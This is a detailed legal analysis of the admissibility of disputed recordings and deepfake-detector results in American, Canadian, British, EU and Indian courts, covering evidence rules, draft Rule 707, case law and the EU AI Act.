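A challenged recording faces a lower standard for admission than a detector's result about it. A prosecutor who offers a threatening voicemail needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. If either side offers a detector's result to show that the voicemail is fake or genuine, that side must persuade the judge that the method behind the result is more likely than not reliable.

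### Rule 702, *Daubert* and *Frye*

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling a qualified expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods. The party must also show that the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Since December 2023, the text of the rule has required the party to show that all this is "more likely than not" true. Furman explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh. If nobody has tested a detector on compressed phone audio, the judge should now consider the lack of testing before the jury hears the result, rather than leave it to cross-examination. Under the note to the 2023 amendment, judges should get an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and forensic experts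 should avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method can err.

Federal judges deciding whether a method is reliable start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. The Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. These questions are guides, so a method can fall short on one and still be admissible. Most states use a similar approach.

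Some states, including New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, still follow *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision that rejected an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, the method must be generally accepted in its field. A new detector with excellent test results could pass under *Daubert* but fail under *Frye* because experts have not yet had time to adopt it.

### The *Daubert* factors applied to a neural detector

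Detectors are easier to test than many forensic methods because a laboratory can make as many fakes as it likes and know which samples are fake. The usual weakness is that the test samples differ from the exhibit. A company may have tested its product on thousands of audiobook clips, but those results are little evidence of how well it works on a shouted threat recorded on a prison phone line. The test must also cover the version of the detector that scored the exhibit.

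Peer review has a similar limit. Researchers have published the designs of many open detectors, including AASIST and TruFor, but reviewers assessed a design and some experiments, not the trained copy on an examiner's computer. Two copies of the same design can perform very differently if trained on different data. For a commercial product, the only detailed study may come from the company's own staff. *Daubert* does not require publication, so a good independent test could make up for this.

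A proponent may cite low error rates that do not apply to the case. The speech detector ARCAS, for example, wrongly flagged far more genuine Polish recordings than English ones. In a dispute over a Polish phone call, an expert who gave only the English figure would be accurate but would understate the risk of flagging a genuine recording as fake. The judge should ask how often the detector flags genuine recordings and how often it misses fakes, at the threshold the examiner used and on material like the exhibit.

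The evidence that standards control a detector's use is weak. An examiner can often choose the threshold, the copy of the file and the crop, and each choice may change the detector's result. The main professional guides to image authentication date from 2018 and 2021, before most of the generators now in use. A laboratory can partly fill the gap in two ways, though neither provides a standard for the whole field. It can write a protocol that fixes the threshold, copy and crop before anyone sees the score. It can also be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, which requires it to validate methods it has developed itself.

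Whether experts generally accept detectors depends on what the party wants the detector to prove. Few experts would object to an examiner using one alongside the file's metadata and the phone's database, but there is much less support for treating a score as proof. NIST's review treats no single technique as sufficient. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, Capra told the federal rules committee at its May 2026 meeting that even the technology companies cannot find a reliable way to detect AI fabrications. The research would give a *Frye* court good reason to exclude a score offered alone.

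In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed a ruling that had excluded STRmix, a program that calculates likelihood ratios for mixed DNA samples. Its record included dozens of peer-reviewed articles and use in forensic laboratories across the country. The detectors tested in the research above have no comparable record, and each new generator would make such a record less relevant.

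A proponent could satisfy Rule 702 today in a favourable case. Suppose the exhibit is a 40-second voicemail in English, and the laboratory has the original file. The laboratory keeps a fixed version of the detector and tests it on several hundred genuine calls and on clones from a dozen generators, all sent over the same network. The expert reports the range of likelihood ratios and says which generators the tests covered. A judge could reasonably admit the expert's testimony. The case for admission is much weaker if the exhibit is a video forwarded through three apps and the expert has only the vendor's advertised accuracy.

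### An expert's opinion and a printout

An examiner who uses a detector as one method among several can explain what it measures, when it fails, and any conflict with the other findings. Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible information if others in their field would reasonably do so. But an examiner's testimony does not make a detector reliable, and it adds nothing if it only repeats the detector's score. The judge can admit the examiner's opinion about a file's metadata and exclude the score.

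Suppose a police officer uploads the voicemail to a website and prints a page that reads "92% AI-generated". Rule 701 does not let an ordinary witness give an opinion that requires specialised knowledge, so the officer cannot testify that the voice is synthetic. The prosecutor might instead offer the page as a computer-generated record.

Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate such a record with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate in place of a witness. Despite the word "accurate", the party has to meet only the low standard for authenticity. An authentic record can still be wrong, as when a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too heavy prints a label with the wrong weight.

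Under the official note to Rule 902(13), quoted in Furman's report, a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable", but it is unclear which rule the objector should use. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on the AI system, but it is unclear whether it applies when nobody testifies as an expert. The hearsay rule probably does not help either, because it exists so that lawyers can cross-examine the person who made a statement, and they cannot cross-examine a program. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the May meeting that under current law a judge could admit a program's analysis through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

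Prosecutors face another restriction if the examiner who ran the detector has left the laboratory. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a substitute expert may not relay an absent analyst's statements to explain the substitute's own opinion if the analyst made those statements for use in the prosecution. Lower courts disagree on whether the substitute may rely on such statements without describing them, and most appear to say no. The absent examiner's notes on which file they ran and how they prepared it are a person's statements, although the detector's raw score is not. It is therefore safer for prosecutors to call the original examiner to testify.

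### Draft Rule 707

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close a gap in the rules for AI output offered without an expert witness. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

| | Published in August 2025 | Revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | The product of artificial intelligence |
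| Test for admission | Refers to the requirements of Rule 702 | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert to show reliability | Not expressly required | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Exception | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court can accept without proof |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule | Required |

Both versions apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. A detector's verdict clearly meets that condition. The revised draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes detectors. A program that calculates a file's hash does none of these and should fall outside the rule. The new exception is for facts beyond reasonable dispute, such as Capra's example of a distance from Google Maps, and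 no detector's verdict is that certain.

The committee considered always requiring an expert to establish reliability, and also requiring one to testify at trial. Members preferred the middle version in the table, which allows proof such as convincing validation studies. Roth understood that version to let the expert sometimes provide a written statement instead of appearing in person.

The draft note tells judges what to consider. The second column below applies its points to a detector.

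| Point in the draft note | What it means for a detector |
|---|---|
| Is the training data representative of the people in the case? | A detector trained on English readers may be unsuitable for a Polish speaker |
| Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances? | Tests on original files do not cover a forwarded copy |
| What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the output? | A saved version can score the file again, but a website may have replaced its model |
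| Have independent bodies evaluated it, and do they and the opponent have access? | The vendor's own benchmark is not enough, and a research licence may be needed |
| Does the opponent know enough about how and why it works? | The opponent needs what a human expert would have to disclose |

Furman's report also covers systems that nobody can explain, which include most neural detectors. Under the draft note, a court should usually find that the party offering such a system's output has not shown the system to be reliable. The party can overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate and an expert who explains how the developers trained the system. In practice, a detector's admission would depend almost entirely on the validation studies.

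If the output is admitted, the note suggests that the judge consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. The opponent might also discredit the output by showing that the system has given inconsistent results. This would be easy to do if the product's spring and autumn versions gave opposite results for the same file.

### Objections to Rule 707 and its status

Of 59 written public comments that arrived by the deadline in February 2026, three supported the published draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was far too broad, since it might cover emails and faxes. Others feared that a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to do without experts.

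The Department of Justice opposes Rule 707. Shapiro, its representative, told the May meeting that the problem had not yet arisen in court and that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which governs how parties present evidence. She was also concerned about familiar forensic tools that combine AI with other technology. She said the exception for undisputed facts would not reliably protect them because judges apply it subjectively.

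Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders already see such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. She said that a plain copy may need no expert, but if someone feeds the data to an AI tool that infers relationships between people, the result is an opinion and needs a different test. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also commented that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases.

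Owens and Roth are more convincing about the gap. Rule 611 gives judges control over the order and manner of presenting evidence, but it contains no test of reliability. The Department's worry about the definition is more persuasive, because many ordinary forensic programs now include some machine learning. The definition causes little difficulty for deepfake detectors, and the rule would mainly stop a party from offering a printout by itself. It would not make the detector more accurate or specify how much validation is enough.

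In May the committee unanimously agreed to discuss the revised version of Rule 707 at its autumn meeting, alongside draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. It had already decided that the changes were large enough to need a new round of public comment. The October panel did not settle the matter, and as of December 2026, Rule 707 has no legal force. It may be shelved, as may draft Rule 901(c). On the usual timetable, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2029.

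### Rulings on other AI output

Rulings on AI-enhanced video and AI calculations give some idea of what judges will ask about a detector. In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, the defendant faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting that a bystander filmed on a smartphone. The ten-second video was already in evidence. The defence also wanted to show an AI-enhanced version because the original was blurred and low-resolution, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

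The judge applied *Frye* in March 2024 and excluded the enhanced version. The software had generated about 16 times as many pixels as the original contained, and the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts accept the method. The judge also feared a "trial within a trial" about a process that other experts could not review.

A detector does not show the jury invented pixels, so one of the dangers in *Puloka* is absent, but the objection about acceptance still applies. *Puloka* also suggests that acceptance must come from the forensic community, because the court looked to that community even though the defence expert had experience in video production. A detector's popularity with newsrooms or social media companies would therefore not show that forensic examiners accept it.

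In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute decided in October 2024, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it reached its answer. The judge put the same investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three answers, ranging from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000. The differences were small, but the judge thought any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing.

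Unlike Copilot, a purpose-built detector should give the same score when the analysis is repeated, provided that the examiner saves the version, the settings and the exact file. However, some software scores randomly chosen frames or a random excerpt of a recording, so its score may change between runs. An expert who simply asks a chatbot whether a photograph is fake would be in much the same position as the expert in *Weber*.

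Admissibility also depends on how the expert uses the tool. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal court in New York allowed testimony from an expert who had asked ChatGPT about the design of a hand tool only after reaching his own conclusions. An examiner whose opinion would stand without the detector has a similarly strong case for being allowed to testify, but admitting that testimony would not establish that the detector's result is reliable.

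### The acquittal of Jaxen Cole

In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Jaxen Cole, a social media personality, of two felony deepfake charges (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). The case was the first brought under the state's deepfake law. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, presented the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated.

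The facts of the case do not support that reading well. Cole had posted a police body-camera video, and prosecutors said someone had digitally changed an officer's words in it. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, the officer is heard telling Cole that he is "obviously the best at what you do" and that the officer enjoys watching Cole's videos. The police had the original recording. Comparing it with the posted clip would show which words the officer never spoke, and would be better evidence of alteration than any detector's score. The newspaper's pretrial reports mention no detector.

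The law defines a deepfake as media in which someone has digitally altered a person's face, body or voice so that the person appears, for example, to say something they never said. This definition does not require AI, and an ordinary audio editor could produce a deepfake. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *TITLE LXII*, the state also had to prove that Cole acted knowingly and for a purpose such as embarrassing, harassing or defaming the officer.

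Cole's lawyer told The Laconia Daily Sun before the trial that the clip was protected satire or parody. Jurors could have agreed that the voice was fake but accepted that defense, or doubted that Cole meant any harm. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict is no evidence that the state failed to prove the alteration, or of how reliable detectors are.

Another part of the same statute bears more directly on false evidence. If a deepfake leads to the arrest of the person it depicts, its maker commits a separate felony and must pay that person's legal costs. There may be no original to compare with the deepfake, so the prosecution might well need a detector. The prosecution would then have to get the detector's result admitted and prove the whole charge beyond reasonable doubt.

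### Access to proprietary detectors

The party opposing a commercial detector's result needs some way to check it, because a defendant who cannot examine the tool may be unable to discover that it errs on recordings like his. But vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy the detector, and forgers could adjust their fakes until it missed them, much as contributors to ASVspoof 5 tuned their generators against stand-in detectors.

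Courts have disagreed over whether the defence must be given the source code of TrueAllele, a commercial program that interprets mixed DNA samples. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence be given access, under an order protecting the company's secrets, so that experts could test the program's reliability before the trial court ruled on admission. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld the admission of TrueAllele results without disclosure of the code, relying on validation studies and the program's acceptance by scientists.

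The reasoning in *Wakefield* is harder to apply to a deepfake detector because it depended on a body of validation that few detectors have. *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey decision on facial recognition, is a closer comparison. Police had used facial recognition to find a robbery suspect, and the appeals court held that the defence was entitled to information about the software, including its error rates and how it worked. The prosecution did not plan to present the match at trial, but the court considered the information important for challenging the investigation.

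Source code is less useful for a neural detector than it was for TrueAllele, because the code may be a standard network that anyone can download, while the behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training. The opponent benefits most from being able to run the same version on recordings of their own choosing. A defendant could then submit 50 genuine voicemails from his own phone and see how many the detector flags. He should also ask for the list of training collections, the validation results and the log of every file the examiner ran. A judge can limit who sees these materials and forbid other uses.

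Federal civil and criminal rules require parties to disclose the bases of an expert's opinion, but a vendor outside the case may resist handing over its detector, and a detection website may no longer have the version that was used. If no one can rerun the analysis, the judge has a good reason to exclude it. Even with a research licence, a defendant without money may have no expert to run the tests.

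### A score as grounds for an inquiry under draft Rule 901(c)

The first step of draft Rule 901(c) would require the party opposing an item of evidence to present evidence that AI fabricated it. At the May meeting, Shapiro asked how anyone could do this if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty and suggested using other signs, such as the device the item came from or its placement among genuine items.

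A percentage reported without error rates should not be enough for admission. A validated result could be, depending on how well the tests match the exhibit. Suppose the other evidence suggests a 1% chance that a recording is fake. A flag from ARCAS would raise that chance to about 70% at the likelihood ratio of about 230 it achieved on one set of English recordings, but only to about 4% at the ratio of about 4 it achieved on the matching Polish set.

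It is less clear whether the opponent's detector evidence must satisfy Rule 702 at this stage, and the draft does not address the question. Furman notes that the evidence rules ordinarily do not bind judges deciding preliminary questions. A judge might therefore consider a report that the jury could not hear. Still, a judge who thought the method unreliable would have little reason to order an inquiry based on its result.

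The first burden might be low. Furman suggested at the meeting that a defendant might meet it with a sworn statement that he is not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. If a credible denial were enough, few litigants would need a detector to open an inquiry. Otherwise, a detector's flag could matter a great deal, and parties would have a reason to try detectors until one flagged the recording. Someone who runs a genuine recording through ten detectors, each with an independent 5% false-positive rate, has a 40% chance of getting at least one flag. The judge should therefore require the opponent to disclose every detector they tried, including those that did not flag the recording.

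A detector may be even less useful to the proponent, who would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. When Liang, Ma and colleagues tested detectors on crisis videos, the detectors passed fakes about as often as genuine clips, so a pass would barely change the odds that the item is authentic.

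## The rules in Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India

Canadian and British courts, like American ones, admit a disputed recording on fairly little evidence but require more from a party who relies on a detector. German and French judges have few rules on admitting evidence and mostly decide how much weight to give each item. In India, a party offering a copy of a recording usually needs a signed certificate that states the file's hash.

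### Canada: the recording

The *Canada Evidence Act* (1985) has covered electronic documents since 2000. Under section 31.1, a party offering one needs "evidence capable of supporting a finding" that the document is what it purports to be, which is almost the wording of US Rule 901(a). The definition covers any data stored by a computer or similar device, including videos, voicemails and screenshots. Many provinces have similar provisions for civil cases. Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson (2026), in *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*, note that the standard for admissibility is not onerous.

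The proponent must also satisfy the best evidence rule, which traditionally required the original. For an electronic document, it is enough to prove that the system storing it was sound. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the court presumes the system was sound if the device was working properly, if the opposing party stored the document, or if someone who is not a party to the case stored it in the ordinary course of business.

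Canadian litigator Kelly Friedman argues that many deepfakes can easily meet this standard (Mach, 2026, *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*). She is right that a phone that works properly can still hold a convincing fake. But the presumption satisfies only the best evidence rule. The proponent still has to authenticate the recording under section 31.1, and the larger weakness is that this section requires so little.

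Courts still exclude some items. In *R. v. Analib-Goortani* (2014), prosecutors charged a police officer with assault and offered a photograph that appeared to show him about to hit a woman with a baton at a Toronto protest. The photograph came from a website and had lost most of its metadata. Both sides called experts, but nobody came forward as the photographer, and the judge excluded the photograph, according to AI Justice Atlas' *Canada* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice. In *Amyda*, the Iowa court also had a video of unknown origin, but the victim could identify the room and the tattoo.

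### *Medow*, *Cheng* and unsupported claims of fakery

In *R. v. Medow* (2025), a man without a lawyer faced charges including assault and obstruction, and suggested that footage from police body cameras and a patrol car might be a deepfake. Justice Brock Jones of the Ontario Court of Justice accepted, without requiring proof, that realistic deepfakes are widespread. But the defendant could point to only one alteration, the blurring of a motorist's face. The judge held that the officers' testimony authenticated the videos and that "mere speculation" was not a reason to exclude them or give them less weight.

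*R. v. Cheng*, decided by the same court earlier that year, also recognised the spread of deepfake technology. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the court agreed that judges must consider the weight of exhibits carefully because electronic records may have been manipulated. The two decisions are compatible if "carefully" means examining an exhibit's source and handling, but they would conflict if it meant giving less weight to every digital exhibit because fakes exist.

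In *R. v. MD* (2024), an Alberta sexual assault case, the defence said that AI might have created a recorded conversation. The judge called the theory "entirely speculative" and convicted the defendant. The judge noted that there was no evidence that the complainant knew how to use such software or knew anyone who did, that she had a particular motive to fabricate the conversation, or that forensic analysis suggested it was fake.

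A defendant with money could try to fill most of those gaps. Justice Jones acknowledged this in *Medow*, warning that most self-represented people cannot afford an expert and that the hearing on authenticity must not become "meaningless". He also repeated an Ontario appeal judge's warning in *R. v. Aslami* (2021) that some electronic evidence may need an expert to authenticate it. Neither warning covers when the prosecution must pay for that expert.

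Canadian courts have little experience with actual deepfakes. According to Mach, by late October 2026 there were no reported civil rulings on an attempt to use deepfake evidence, and the criminal cases had mostly involved the deepfake defence.

### The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, released guidance on digital media evidence on 20 October 2026, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). The guidance includes checklists for judges, but it is not binding and creates no new law. Lee gives a more detailed account.

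Judges should treat authentication, reliability and weight as separate questions. They should also distinguish claims that someone tampered with a stored file from claims that its content was never real. Storage logs can help establish that nobody altered a video after it was saved, but not that the scene it shows was real. The Council adds that routine use of a system does not prove authenticity, which answers part of Friedman's objection.

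The most practical advice is to ask who vouches for the recording. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" can show that they had the file, but very little about its content. Without a better witness, the recording may still be admissible, but it may carry less weight. A party who alleges fakery needs support, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or somebody's reason to fabricate. As with the similar list in the American committee's papers, the edits and the missing original can have innocent causes.

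### Canada: the detector's result

The Council regards commercial detectors as useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether an item is real. A judge may use a detector's result only as an aid, and a party who relies on one should call an expert to explain the method and its error rates. A screenshot from a detection website would not be enough.

Canadian courts admit expert evidence under *R. v. Mohan* (1994) if it is relevant and necessary, comes from a properly qualified expert, and is not barred by another exclusionary rule. The judge then weighs its benefits against its risks. For novel science, the proponent must also show that the method is reliable, and in *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000) the Supreme Court of Canada drew on the *Daubert* factors to assess reliability. It upheld the exclusion of a test of sexual preference that was accepted in therapy but had not been shown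 to work as forensic proof. Similarly, a newsroom's use of a detector to sort suspicious clips does not show that the detector's score is reliable as forensic evidence.

However, it is unsettled whether AI evidence is novel science, expert evidence or something else. The Law Commission of Ontario (2025) lists this among the open questions in its report on a roundtable about AI in criminal justice. Treating a detector as novel science makes sense while its error rate can change with each new generator.

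The expert's qualifications also matter. In *R. c. Azubuike* (2024), a Quebec fraud case, the defence suggested that AI might have cloned the voices in recorded phone calls. The court found that the defence's proposed witness was not a qualified expert in voice cloning and voice analysis, and a jury later convicted the defendant.

Maura Grossman is co-directing a Canadian project to build a free, open-source detector for courts, in which several algorithms vote on each item. She said in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) that the algorithms' results differed too much to be helpful in the two real-life situations where she had tried it. Two attempts are too few to measure accuracy. Still, a tool that shows when its algorithms disagree is safer for a court than one that averages their votes into a percentage that looks certain.

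Ontario may soon have rules for AI evidence in civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent the attorney general a draft, with revised text expected in November 2026. Under the draft, a court could require the party offering acknowledged AI evidence to identify the system, its training data and its inputs, and to support its validity and reliability. This would seem to cover a deepfake detector's report, since an AI system produces it.

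The draft would presume evidence inadmissible once the court finds that it is undisclosed AI content, but it does not help a judge make that finding. If "AI-generated" included slight changes, the presumption could also exclude a genuine photograph that a phone had sharpened, unless the proponent rebutted it.

### England and Wales

In a criminal trial in England and Wales, the prosecution must make out a prima facie case that a disputed recording is original and authentic. The leading case, *R v Robson* (1972), concerned tape recordings and required evidence of their history up to their production in court. The jury then decides whether to believe the recording. A judge can also exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair.

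In civil cases, a party is taken to accept that a document disclosed by the other side is authentic unless they serve a notice requiring its proof at trial. They must serve the notice by the last date for serving witness statements or within seven days of disclosure, whichever is later. "Document" includes a recording, so a lawyer who first suspects on the eve of trial that a voicemail was cloned may be too late to serve notice.

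Someone who claims that a video is a deepfake may be lying or simply mistaken. McDermott Rees and Koenig, in *Can't believe your eyes*, tell barristers about a Pennsylvania mother whom police arrested in 2021 for allegedly making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. An officer said that anyone with a smartphone could make them, but the videos turned out to be real.

An expert's opinion in a criminal case needs a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Under the Criminal Practice Directions, which supplement the procedural rules, judges should consider the quality of the expert's data, the validity of the methods, the margin of uncertainty and whether other experts have reviewed the work. These points resemble the *Daubert* factors, so a detector would face much the same difficulties as in an American court. In civil cases, the court permits expert evidence only if it is reasonably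 required.

The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, in force since October 2023, adds requirements for laboratories in criminal cases, but only for the activities it defines. For these activities, a laboratory must validate its method for the intended use and show that its staff are competent. Many also require accreditation. A breach does not automatically exclude the evidence, but the court may take the breach into account. A defence lawyer should ask whether the laboratory's declaration of compliance covers detecting synthetic media or only copying data from phones.

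### The presumption that computers work properly

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof of proper operation, but Parliament repealed it in 1999. The presumption later became notorious because the Post Office had prosecuted branch managers using evidence from its faulty Horizon accounting system.

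In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the law. It closed that April. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), legal academics who study AI in criminal justice, responded in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*. In the abstract, they call both section 69 and the presumption "simply outdated", because the justice system now uses models whose outputs are probabilities.

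No reform appears to have followed. In September 2026 the ministry's page was still labelled "Closed call for evidence", and the government that had issued the call was no longer in office.

The academics' criticism applies especially to detectors. A detector can run exactly as its developers intended and still classify a genuine Polish phone call as fake, so proper operation is not evidence of a low error rate. The presumption also does not help show that the recording itself is genuine, since a working phone stores a deepfake as faithfully as a real video. A court should therefore require the expert to prove the detector's reliability separately.

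### Scotland

Scottish courts look first to a recording's provenance. In *Gubinas v HM Advocate* (2017), the appeal court held that once a party has proved where footage came from, the images are evidence in their own right. Jurors may rely on what they see even if witnesses describe the events differently. That makes proof of provenance especially important when a party alleges a deepfake.

In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), the UK Supreme Court set out the Scottish test for expert evidence. The evidence must help the court, and the witness must be impartial and have the necessary knowledge and experience. A reliable body of knowledge must also support the opinion. A vendor's confidential benchmark would be weak support for an expert's opinion.

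Scotland also requires corroboration in criminal cases. One witness's testimony cannot prove a crucial fact without evidence from "a second independent source", according to *Raitt on Evidence*, a textbook quoted by Ali. The crucial facts are that the crime occurred and that the accused committed it.

Whether a detector could supply corroboration seems undecided, and the answer probably depends on the charge. Suppose a woman testifies that a man threatened her, and the prosecution plays a voicemail from her phone. An expert who finds no sign of synthesis makes the voicemail more credible, but the finding is not independent evidence of the threat because it comes from the same file. The phone company's record of a call from the man's number would be a much better second source. Agreement among several detectors, Ali's abductive corroboration, would have the same defect.

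The position could differ if the man were charged with making a deepfake. An expert's finding that the file is synthetic is independent of his confession, so it could help corroborate that a fake existed. The finding would still need to be reliable enough to be admitted, and it could not identify him as the maker.

### Free evaluation in the European Union

The European Union has no general code of evidence, so national law governs. In Germany, both criminal and civil judges decide according to their free conviction, formed from everything they have heard. German law has no separate low threshold for sending a disputed recording to a jury. If a civil judge is not convinced that a voicemail is genuine, the party who needed it to prove a fact loses on that point.

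German judges must give reasons and may not ignore established science. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1998 that the polygraph tests it had examined were wholly unsuitable as evidence, which allows a court to refuse a request to use one. In 1999 it set minimum scientific standards for psychologists who assess whether a witness's statement is credible. They must start by assuming the statement is untrue and test whether the evidence forces them to abandon that assumption.

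Neither decision concerned deepfakes, but together they suggest how a German court might handle a detector. A detector that performs no better than guessing on clips like the exhibit resembles the polygraph. An expert using a validated detector would still have to test the competing explanations for a high score, including compression.

France also has a broad freedom of proof. In December 2023 its highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, held that a civil judge may no longer automatically reject a secret recording. The judge must weigh the right to prove a case against the other rights at stake, and may admit the recording if it is indispensable and the intrusion is proportionate. The ruling dealt with how an employer had obtained its evidence. The judge must still evaluate whether the recording is authentic.

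In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on data from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that police had infiltrated. One member state had obtained the data from another under a European Investigation Order. The court held that criminal courts must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. By analogy, a defendant convicted mainly on a score from a secret detector would have a strong objection.

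### Detectors under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk. Its list of high-risk uses (Annex III) includes systems intended for use by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities to evaluate the reliability of evidence when investigating or prosecuting crimes. It also includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law.

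The Act does not name deepfake detectors in either entry, and its drafting history does not settle whether they are high-risk. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed police systems for detecting deepfakes as a separate high-risk use. Legislators kept the item on the reliability of evidence but removed the one on deepfakes, and the removal suggests that they did not want every police detector to be high-risk. But a detector sold to police for testing whether an exhibit is genuine closely fits the wording of the remaining item.

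| Use of the detector | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Police laboratory tests a voicemail for a prosecution | High-risk, as a system that evaluates the reliability of evidence |
| Judge, or an expert acting for the court, tests a disputed video | Probably high-risk, as a system that helps a court to interpret facts |
| Defence expert or private litigant tests an exhibit | Probably outside both entries |
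| Police sort online clips with no criminal case in view | Probably outside the entry on evidence |

A provider can argue that its system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. That argument would be hard to maintain if the system's score could determine whether a court believes the main exhibit.

The provider of a high-risk detector must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, and design the detector for human oversight and automatic logging. The instructions must state how accurate the detector is. These duties would give a defendant's expert useful material to request, but they are not rules of admissibility, so a national court could admit a result from a detector that breaches them or give no weight to a result from one that complies.

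Under the Act as adopted, these obligations were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on the obligations will need to check the amended text for the date that applies. Systems already in use have separate transitional rules, which originally gave public authorities' older systems until August 2030 to comply.

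### India

The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, India's evidence statute since 1 July 2024, imposes the most formal requirements. Under section 63, a party who offers a copy of an electronic record must file a certificate with it. The person in charge of the device or its management signs one part and an expert signs the other. The certificate identifies the device and gives the file's hash and the algorithm used to compute it.

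The certificate can reveal later tampering if the hash is sound. The form lists SHA-1 and MD5 alongside SHA-256, although neither of the older functions is safe to rely on alone. The form does not require the expert to say whether the content is synthetic, so someone could generate a video, store it on a phone and obtain a correct certificate for it. The certificate requirement also means a person with one important screenshot may have to find an expert before the court will consider it.

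India's Supreme Court held in 2020 that the owner of the original device could avoid the certificate by producing the device and testifying. That ruling applied the previous statute, but the new one has a similar provision, so the exception may still apply. The new statute also treats a record from proper custody as primary evidence "unless it is disputed". It does not specify how much support a dispute needs, so a bare allegation of a deepfake might remove that status.

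Indian courts have long been cautious about recorded speech. In *Ram Singh v. Col. Ram Singh* (1985), the Supreme Court required proof of the speaker's identity, proof that the recording was accurate, and evidence ruling out tampering. Voice cloning makes the last requirement very hard to meet, since no detector can rule out every voice generator.

The Delhi High Court considered possible deepfakes in *Nirmaan Malhotra v. Tushita Kaul* (2024), where a husband opposed paying maintenance by relying on photographs that he said showed his wife's adultery. The judges said it was unclear whether the photographs showed her, observed that "we are living in the era of deepfakes", and left him to prove the allegation in the family court. They did not find that the photographs were fake. Unlike the judge in *Medow*, they put the burden on the person offering the photographs without requiring evidence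 of manipulation.

Indian law lets specially skilled people give expert opinions and separately provides for government-notified examiners of electronic evidence. It has no fixed list like the *Daubert* factors, but the Supreme Court held in *State of Himachal Pradesh v. Jai Lal* (1999) that experts must give the judge the scientific criteria needed to test their conclusions. An examiner who reports "92% fake" but cannot explain the detector's error rates would not meet this requirement.

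### Burdens and expert tests compared

| System | What the proponent of a recording must show | What a party relying on a detector must show |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Evidence capable of supporting a finding of authenticity | A qualified expert and necessary evidence, plus reliability if the science is novel |
| England and Wales, criminal | A prima facie case that the recording is original and authentic | A sufficiently reliable scientific basis |
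| England and Wales, civil | Authenticity, if the opponent gives notice in time | That the expert evidence is reasonably required, to get the court's permission |
| Scotland | Provenance, with corroboration of the crucial facts in a criminal case | A skilled, impartial expert and a reliable body of knowledge |
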